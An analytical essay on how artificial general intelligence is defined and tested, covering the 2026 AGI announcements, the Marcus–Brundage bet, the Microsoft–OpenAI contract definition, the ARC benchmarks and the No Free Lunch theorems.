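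Chess is the best-known example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the field changed its view of what separates people from machines after chess, Go and chatbots.

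Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind about chess. People had treated it as a sign of general intelligence because they thought only a broad mind could play it well. Deep Blue played it well by searching enormous numbers of positions with rules written for chess, which was no help with anything else. A sceptic who wants to discount another task should likewise show that a narrow method is enough for it. Discounting a task just because a machine did it would apply to every task, whatever method the machine used.

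Even then, chess is still a task people can do, and a program that plays it can do one more thing than an otherwise identical program that can't. So a sceptic may stop treating chess as a sign of *other* abilities, but anyone who measures generality by breadth of performance has to keep counting it.

### Has the meaning of AGI become weaker?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of reaching their conclusion about language models by redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including transfer to new situations, but that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do economically useful work, often as commercial incentives grew.

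The early definitions support only part of this history. Goertzel and Pennachin's book supports it best, because their definition required autonomous self-control, which Chen and colleagues consider unnecessary, as well as learning to solve new problems. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention transfer, but it covers far more than any fixed list of tests. Gubrud's 1997 definition, the oldest, fits least well. He asked for systems that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, but he also defined them by the industrial and military work they could take over from people.

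Defining AGI by work is therefore as old as the term. OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, when language models could do very little paid work, so it can't have chosen the definition to fit what they could do. People didn't all start with one standard and then lower it. But Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are right that a system couldn't meet any of these early definitions just by passing a fixed set of exams.

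Chen and colleagues argue against such critics that a hypothesis has become a dogma if its supporters revise it after each success, always predicting failure just beyond what machines have achieved. This reply could be made to the critics' treatment of mathematics. The critics write that proofs of open problems posed by Paul Erdős don't change their assessment, because the models mostly recombined existing techniques and some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure.

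That may be true of those problems. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, produced by one of its models, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That problem is famous, so obscurity can't explain why it was open. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, the critics could still say that it only recombined known techniques, but they would need to explain, preferably before the next proof appears, what a proof that did more would look like.

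Some people also now use "AGI" for a higher standard than before. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who says that many people now use the term for what he would call superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. A system could easily meet one of these standards and fail the other, but this difference doesn't show that either man has changed his standard.

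### The announcements of 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March, "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026). According to R&D World, his standard required only that an AI agent create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. Huang added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

On 6 September Jensen Huang announced AGI again, this time crediting GPT-6 Astra, and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he no longer mentioned a billion-dollar company. His evidence had also changed, since in March he had cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026). Without a stated standard, nobody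 can show whether the September announcement was right.

Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, since Nvidia sells the chips that train these models. Aguilera Briones sensibly argues that profiting from a definition doesn't make it false, but that the author's interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. Huang's interest is a good reason to ask for an independent test, but we can't predict the result from it.

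OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a more interesting case because he had already said roughly what he expected. In the spring he put himself at "70 to 80% there". He predicted that AGI would come within a couple of years and that its abilities would still be uneven, but that even at its weakest it would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. By September he was saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

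OpenAI's own results make this look early by his spring standard. AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of these tasks may be too hard for most people as well, so the scores aren't conclusive. But if Astra has a floor under almost any task, its failures should be rare, and anyone who thinks it has one should be able to say which failures don't count and why. Roytburg reports a more everyday check by the economist Basil Halperin, who had to watch over GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. Because he used a different model, his experience isn't evidence about Astra.

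In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, held just before the launch, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined word with a test. Yet AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed, some of them decades old. These include Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's challenge to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do the jobs people are paid for.

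Using a long list of existing tests is a good precaution because it stops whoever makes the comparison from choosing only the tests Astra passes or only the ones it fails. But the list can't settle the question, because the tests measure different things and nobody has agreed how to combine them. The evidence also has gaps. For the imitation game, AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

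AGI Society also points out that people can make a claim of generality fit by changing the *system* it describes instead of the tasks. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Crediting Astra with both jobs treats a company's collection of models as one system. If one model plays chess, another translates and a third drives a car, it doesn't follow that any of them is general.

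### Ten tasks set in advance

The clearest attempt to set a standard in advance is a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Brundage bet that AI would succeed at eight by the end of 2027. He will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins.

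They divide the tasks into three levels.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write sound legal briefs; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

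The bet also limits how far developers can tailor a system. Ten separate programs wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as Oscar-calibre, so that task is imprecise even though it was set in advance.

The threshold is very high. An ordinary adult might manage the four easiest tasks, and one who was also a good lawyer and programmer might manage six. Reaching eight would also require completing two of the four hardest, which almost nobody could do. Success would be impressive evidence of breadth, but a system could fail and still be as general as any human.

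Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to these ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the idea that he invented a harder test after the easier one, since the bet is from 2024 and Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in 2025. Roytburg also gets the relationship wrong by presenting the list as a way to make that definition tangible, because few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as one of the tasks requires.

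Forrester's complaint is fairer if it is about which standard Marcus cites, because someone who holds two standards can always respond to a success by citing the harder one. Marcus could avoid this by saying that the adult standard decides whether a system is AGI, and that the bet is about something more demanding.

Marcus also made a testable forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Astra's results bear on at least two of them. It learned unfamiliar games, although ARC's small grid worlds are much simpler than most video games. OpenAI says it also formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the current proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Marcus and Brundage publicly disclosed that they had changed this task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns.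 The change made it easier for the side Marcus is betting against.

### A definition with money attached

OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The two companies needed a definition of AGI for their contract, and they copied the economic one in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word. The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

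This definition is hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which people the system has to outperform, how anyone could tell that it does before companies put it to work, and how to value many jobs. The companies' answers changed over the years.

| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights, which covered technology from before AGI |
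| 2023 | Much the same, plus the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that a panel of experts confirms | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | No test in the announced terms | Nothing in the announced terms |

The profit condition comes from press reports summarised in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. So this change made AGI harder to declare, whereas redefining the word to fit current systems would have made it easier. The change also protected investors. The $100 billion figure was the most that early investors were entitled to receive, and wasn't based on a theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted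 $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023.

Microsoft and OpenAI brought in the panel in October 2025 without announcing what definition of AGI the panel would use. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term", and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Yet a great deal of money depended on the term. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

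The terms Microsoft announced in April 2026 replaced the AGI condition with a 2030 end date and a cap on total payments. Microsoft also keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. When Brockman said five months later that AGI had arrived, his claim could no longer end the payments, and no panel remained to check it.

### Each ARC test gives way to another

At first, the ARC tests look like a sceptic's list of things AI can't do, with each item removed once AI can do it. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first set of puzzles but only about 3% on its replacement, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. After models mastered the second set too, the games of ARC-AGI-3 replaced it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games and that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% three months later. Astra then scored nearly full marks with its reasoning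 preserved, and the foundation is already planning another test.

ARC Prize replies that it is measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so its tests have to change as the gap does. It has kept the same definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it also said that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. It considers the games too limited for that because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

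ARC Prize's leaderboard from autumn 2026 supports this defence.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |

These models score almost the same on the first set of puzzles but very differently on the games. Some of the difference may come from the harness, but Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is still far above DeepSeek's 3.3%. The games therefore revealed a difference that the puzzles missed, which a sceptic never does by merely deciding that a task no longer counts as evidence of intelligence.

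Even so, a series of replacements needs some way to end. Chollet's proposal, quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, is that we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This could happen, so his scepticism is falsifiable. But someone can always ask for more time to think of another puzzle. The proposal would be easier to test with a limit, such as a year of searching by a team of a certain size.

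The next test may also break his rule. ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. Most people can't do either at a high level. If the test required that level, a failure would no longer show a gap between the machine and an ordinary person, and the foundation would find it much harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts.

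### What training does to a test

Lukas Donkers, a designer of the games, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving them wouldn't show that we have AGI, but that as long as they remained unsolved, we could be confident that we didn't. This is nearly right, but a short calculation shows what is missing and how training for a test weakens it as evidence.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are general, and that a general model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a narrow one 30% of the time. Then 190 general models and 240 narrow ones pass. A model that passes has a 44% chance (190 in 430) of being general, up from 20% before the test. Of the 570 models that fail, only 10 are general, or less than 2%. Failure is the stronger evidence, as Donkers says, but a pass still more than doubles the chance that a model is general.

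Now suppose developers train their models on thousands of similar problems, and 90% of the narrow ones learn to pass. Then 720 narrow models pass along with the 190 general ones, so a model that passes has only a 21% chance of being general. The test no longer distinguishes the two kinds of model, even if its questions are the same and nobody cheated.

In a February 2026 post quoted in intenex's Hacker News thread, Chollet predicted that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2". Astra did so in about seven months. In its report on the model, which Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

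The speed of the rise doesn't show how much of it came from targeting. But if Astra succeeded because it was trained on similar games, it should do much worse on unfamiliar games of another kind, and that is easy to check.

### Revising a concept honestly

People often have good reasons to change a definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an everyday concept with a more precise one. In 1950 he wrote that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps us state general laws) and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

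His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales, and nobody accuses them of changing the definition just to keep whales out. The new concept was less similar to the old one but much more fruitful, because animals that are fish in the zoologists' sense have far more in common than animals that merely live in water.

Some definitions of AGI do poorly on the same criteria. A threshold of $100 billion in profit is simple and exact, but it isn't similar to anything people meant by general intelligence. It isn't fruitful either, because you can infer very little about what else a system can do from the fact that it earned that much. The software behind a big search engine, for example, would have qualified long ago. Chollet's definition is more fruitful if systems that learn quickly in one area turn out to learn quickly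 in others, but it is less exact because nobody can calculate his formula.

Carnap's criteria don't rule out all refitting. A company could find a definition that was exact, simple and fairly similar to the original concept, and adopt it because its latest model happened to meet it. Fruitfulness is the best protection, but it takes time to show. In the meantime, it helps to state the test in advance, just as medical researchers register what a trial will measure before they see the results.

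People can still learn from what they notice afterwards. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for new ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests existing ones. It also warns that researchers can easily present exploratory findings as if they had planned them. The maker of the office program may well have discovered, by looking at its 12 successes, that some tasks belong together. The maker should then name the kind of task it has in mind and let someone else write 15 new ones. If the program also does 12 of those, the narrower claim has passed a real test, although the program has still failed the original one.

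### Would it be better to drop the word?

Some researchers would rather drop AGI as a goal than keep arguing about it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about what society should want from AI. It collects eight meanings of "generality" in the field, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the ability to learn any task, and success on data the system hasn't seen. It recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and say what each is for. Goldfeder and colleagues also consider AGI a poor goal and want to replace it with a measure of adaptability.

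OpenAI and Microsoft have shown that dropping the term AGI can work. Their agreement now relies on a date and a cap on payments, which are much easier to check. But this was possible because they didn't need to know whether a system was general. Legislators who want to regulate systems with broad abilities do need to know. The European Union's law avoids the term AGI but uses "significant generality" as a criterion, so anyone applying it still has to decide whether breadth of performance is enough to count as generality.

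Others think the term has blurred as a natural result of progress. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had once pictured AGI as a single moment and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, AGI can be a good enough goal from a distance even if, as systems get closer to it, no exact point turns out to mark where it begins. That doesn't make the goal a mistake, and people can benefit from the systems without settling where AGI starts.

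This comparison describes vagueness well and explains why developers can do useful work without agreeing on when AGI will have arrived. The boundary matters more when money depends on it, as Microsoft and OpenAI found. The comparison also assumes that everyone is heading for the same city. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities, so they won't necessarily converge as systems improve. If one traveller is going to London in England and the other to London in Ontario, their disagreement about whether they have arrived gets worse as they approach either one.

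## Does the dispute disappear if learning counts as one more task?

If learning something new is just another task, a performance definition can include it, and the performance and capability definitions may not conflict. For example, when GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, it was transferring what it already knew and also earning a score.

1. A system transfers what it has learned if it uses it to succeed on tasks of a different kind.
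2. Testers can check for this by giving the system an unfamiliar problem and a limited amount of practice.
3. Such a test has a stated way of judging success, so it is a task.
4. A performance definition can include any task, so it can include a wide range of these.
5. A system that does well on all of them has whatever transfer the capability definition requires.
6. The two definitions therefore apply to the same systems and differ only in wording.

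*The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI as a system that can adapt, meaning that it reaches a set score on most tasks after limited practice. The definition also requires transfer, which is measured by comparing two copies of the system. One copy first works through a number of tasks, then both face newly drawn ones, and the experienced copy must score higher by a set margin.

This argument answers the objection that a performance definition has to ignore learning. Learning tasks would also have revealed the weakness of system B, which solved 90 tasks of familiar kinds but only 12 of 100 unfamiliar ones.

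The wording of such tasks needs care, though. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, and the experienced copy practises on 50 random draws. Because some draws are repeats, it will have seen about 40 different tasks. If it memorises those answers and learns nothing else, it will outscore a copy that knows nothing by about 40 points. *The Relativity of AGI* includes a transfer requirement to exclude a mere bag of separate skills, but this memoriser would pass. Testers could fix the problem by scoring only tasks that the experienced copy hasn't seen. They would also need to account for systems that already score highly without practice. If the test required a ten-point improvement, a system that started at 95 out of 100 would fail because it could gain at most five points.

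### What is left to disagree about

Any set of learning tasks is only a sample from a wider range, so a performance definition still has to cover what a system *would* do on tasks nobody has set, as it did with system B. A defender of the definition can reasonably accept the "would" but deny that it refers to anything hidden. If testers pick 1,000 tasks at random from the range, the system's average on them will be within about 4.3 percentage points of its average over the whole range at least 95% of the time. An insurer can likewise predict how many houses in a town will burn down next year without any theory of fire, but only as long as the town stays much the same.

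The two definitions may also differ over prior experience. Two systems might both learn every game in a test within 20 trials, although one had practised on a million similar games and the other had never played any. Chollet's formula would score them differently. A defender of the performance definition can reply that earlier practice matters only because the practised system may do worse on other kinds of game, which belong in the range of tasks too. If the two would learn everything equally well, she sees no reason to call one more general. This reply is hard to answer. The unpractised system needed less experience, which is impressive, but that seems to describe how it became general rather than how general it is.

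Block's table is a stronger objection, because it shows that step 5 is false. Suppose a tester spends forty minutes teaching the table an invented card game and then plays against it. The table already stores every sensible continuation of that conversation, so it plays well. It succeeds at any learning task that fits into an hour of typing, even though it never learns anything.

The best reply is that nobody could build such a table, because any system that could exist would need transfer to succeed on a wide enough range of learning tasks. This is probably true, and it means that the two definitions will agree about every system anyone is likely to test. But if the system succeeds because it transfers what it has learned, its success is evidence of transfer rather than transfer itself. The defender can avoid that conclusion by saying that the table is generally intelligent, as Legg and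 Hutter would.

She can also point out that explaining success doesn't require one general capacity. A system might learn new games because it remembers well, plans ahead and notices regularities, and each of these could have its own mechanism. A capability definition can allow this too. The two sides differ more over prediction. A score of 85% on unfamiliar games supports a prediction about more games from the same range, but by itself it is no reason to expect success elsewhere. To predict that, we need to know what the system carries over and whether that helps on the new tasks.

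### The No Free Lunch theorem

The No Free Lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, show that no system can be good at learning for every possible set of tasks.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that search for something, such as the highest point in a landscape, by checking one place at a time. They assumed a finite number of places and possible heights, and counted only visits to new places. They proved that for any two search programs, a₁ and a₂,

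$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is a possible landscape, m is the number of places visited, and d is the list of heights found there. Over all possible landscapes, both programs are equally likely to find any given list of heights, so a program that always heads uphill does no better on average than one that always heads downhill, even if the goal is to find the highest point.

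A similar theorem applies to learning from examples, and a small case is easy to check by hand. Suppose each of three points has the value 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments. A learner sees the first two values and has to predict the third. One rule, Repeat, predicts that the third value will equal the second, and another, Switch, predicts that it will differ.

| Values at the three points | Repeat predicts | Switch predicts | Which rule is right |
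|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Switch |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Repeat |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule could do better. For any first two values, exactly two assignments fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

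The same counting works for larger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 possible inputs, numbered 0 to 18, and the same 19 possible outputs. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit these examples. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but exactly one in 19 of those functions sends it there, the same fraction as for every other output.

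Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either if every sequence of problems is equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one of these functions. Each day they all receive an input, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After inputs of 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if all functions were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will get the next new input right, the same fraction as before selection.

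### What the theorem doesn't imply

None of this shows that all learners are equally good in the real world. The theorem for learning gives every assignment of values equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the values a learner has seen are then no evidence about the values it hasn't. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases.

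Excluding even a few cases can make one rule more accurate than the other. Suppose the values in the table never change more than once, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Repeat is then right in four of the six remaining cases, and Switch in only two.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search programs perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and rearranging a problem's values in any way must give a problem that is also in the set. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, you will open two boxes on average, whatever order you choose. If it is never in the third box and equally likely to be in either of the others, you will open 1.5 on average if you leave the third box until last and 2.5 if you start with it. Igel and Toussaint think the problems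 people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

But structure alone doesn't favour any particular learner. If the third value always differed from the second, the range would be highly structured and Repeat would always be wrong. Wolpert (2020) illustrates this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* with two scientists who test learning methods on data they have set aside. One picks the method that did best, and the other picks the worst. The two scientists do equally well over all possible problems. Everyone prefers the first scientist, but Wolpert says nobody has managed to formally state the assumption about the world that would justify that preference.

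Real datasets offer some evidence about the world's structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that they could greatly compress the labels in many of these datasets, which is almost never possible with random labels. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the data had nothing to do with pictures. This suggests that a preference for simple patterns helps with many tasks that look unrelated. It doesn't refute the theorem, because it concerns only the problems people actually have.

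The theorem also gives less support than it may seem to the view that AI systems should specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues use it, along with evidence that training on one task can harm performance on another, to argue that a system asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" won't match a specialist at protein folding unless it develops specialised parts. The evidence about training is relevant, but the theorem implies only that a learner's success on some problems must be offset by worse performance on others, among all possible problems. Those others could all be patternless problems that nobody will ever want to solve, so the learner could still fold both proteins and laundry very well.

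### Is generality relative for both sides?

Generality is relative to a range of tasks on either definition. The performance definition needs a range over which to average performance. Transfer also requires a range, and its tasks must have something in common, or what a system learned on some of them couldn't help with others. Defining generality as a capacity to learn *any* task wouldn't remove the need for a range, since no system has that capacity.

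The capability definition is also relative to what the learner starts with, even for an ideal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that favours short programs and lets them use all the information the learner already has. No computer could run it exactly, but they prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains further information about the answers.

Generality can be relative without being arbitrary. A master key is general relative to the locks in one building and may be useless next door, but it does open every door in that building, and its shape explains why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning methods in a similar way. Many standard methods take assumptions as input along with the data, and we can reasonably expect such a method to do as well as possible given those assumptions.

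Wolpert and Macready's theorem also gives some support to the capability definition, because it shows that a program's performance depends on how closely the program is "aligned" with the problems it faces. If a system keeps succeeding on unseen tasks, something about it must fit the structure of those tasks. Capability theorists want to find that fit, though it may consist of many separate features and may not extend to a different range of tasks.

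### Can anyone certify that a system is general?

*The Relativity of AGI* goes further, arguing that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. Specifying these is good advice, and doing so would have improved the AGI announcements of 2026. But the paper's theorems prove less than it claims they do.

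One theorem shows that the same system can qualify as AGI under one weighting of tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight on a single task, first one the system does well and then one it does badly. But generality doesn't mean success on one task. The proof doesn't show whether the verdict would change between two broad ranges of tasks that people might choose, which is the more interesting question.

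The paper also proves that the lowest average any weighting can produce equals the system's score on its worst task, and concludes that no threshold for average performance can define AGI independently of the weights. But a system that scores at least 70 on every task in a list will average at least 70 under any weighting. Requiring a minimum score on every task is very demanding and still depends on the list, but it is a well-defined standard.

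The claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system is true only if the system is already at the failure limit. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, disqualifying it would require moving more than 4% of the total weight onto tasks it fails.

The result about finite evidence has a similar weakness. No finite test can reliably classify every case, because some failure rates will be too close to the 5% limit. But random sampling can settle the cases that aren't close, as it can with two-digit sums.

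Finally, *The Relativity of AGI* argues that no program can certify AGI by examining a system's code. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no program can correctly answer, for every other program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, but the paper's own definition limits a system's time and memory. For a finite list of tasks, a certifier could therefore, in principle, run the system on each one until its time was up. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program, so mathematicians can still prove that a particular program does what it should. In practice, certifying a general system is hard mainly because there are too many tasks to try.

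### Does evaluation need a real underlying intelligence?

If both definitions depend on a range of tasks, we could specify the range, measure average performance across it and stop using the concept of intelligence. Dhar and colleagues recommend roughly this. They distinguish the aim of building systems that do many tasks from "realism", the assumption that a real property called intelligence underlies those systems' success. They think evaluation needs only the aim.

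Part of their case is that intelligence test scores don't predict what users care about. Models that do better on the ARC puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it is weak evidence against an underlying capacity, because voters may also favor a pleasant style and ARC may measure the capacity poorly.

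They also tell a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first focuses on handball and badminton, and her robot fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands. The third aims for good average performance and succeeds, because her robot learns a representation that "transfers flexibly across all tasks". But a capability theorist would call such a representation an underlying capability. They also don't explain why the incompatible demands defeat the second engineer but not the third.

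Realism in their formal sense is harder to reject than they suggest. It holds that some list of numbers describing the system determines how well it does on each task, and the complete list of a model's parameters would meet that condition. Researchers can usefully dispute whether a *short* list would be enough, and they can investigate this without deciding whether to call that list intelligence.

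Dhar and colleagues also claim a mathematical guarantee that testing a system on n tasks, with m examples of each, reduces the uncertainty about its average in proportion to 1/√(nm). Their derivation supports only a weaker guarantee, the sum of two terms that shrink roughly as 1/√m and 1/√n. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, and ignoring constants, the claimed figure is 0.001 and the supported one is about 0.11. Extra examples of the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks. The paper's advice to test on many different tasks still holds, and this correction makes it more important.

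Even the corrected guarantee applies only if future tasks come from the same range as the tested ones. Dhar and colleagues recommend generality partly because it copes with changing uses, but when the range changes, the average score on the old tasks no longer supports a prediction. They suggest that general behaviour may come from "shared inductive biases", meaning assumptions that help with many learning problems. If so, knowing those assumptions would help testers predict which new tasks a system can handle. Dhar and colleagues are right that an evaluator who samples from a stable range doesn't need a theory of what produces the scores, but predicting how a system will do in a new job requires at least a partial theory. That theory doesn't have to describe a single thing called intelligence.
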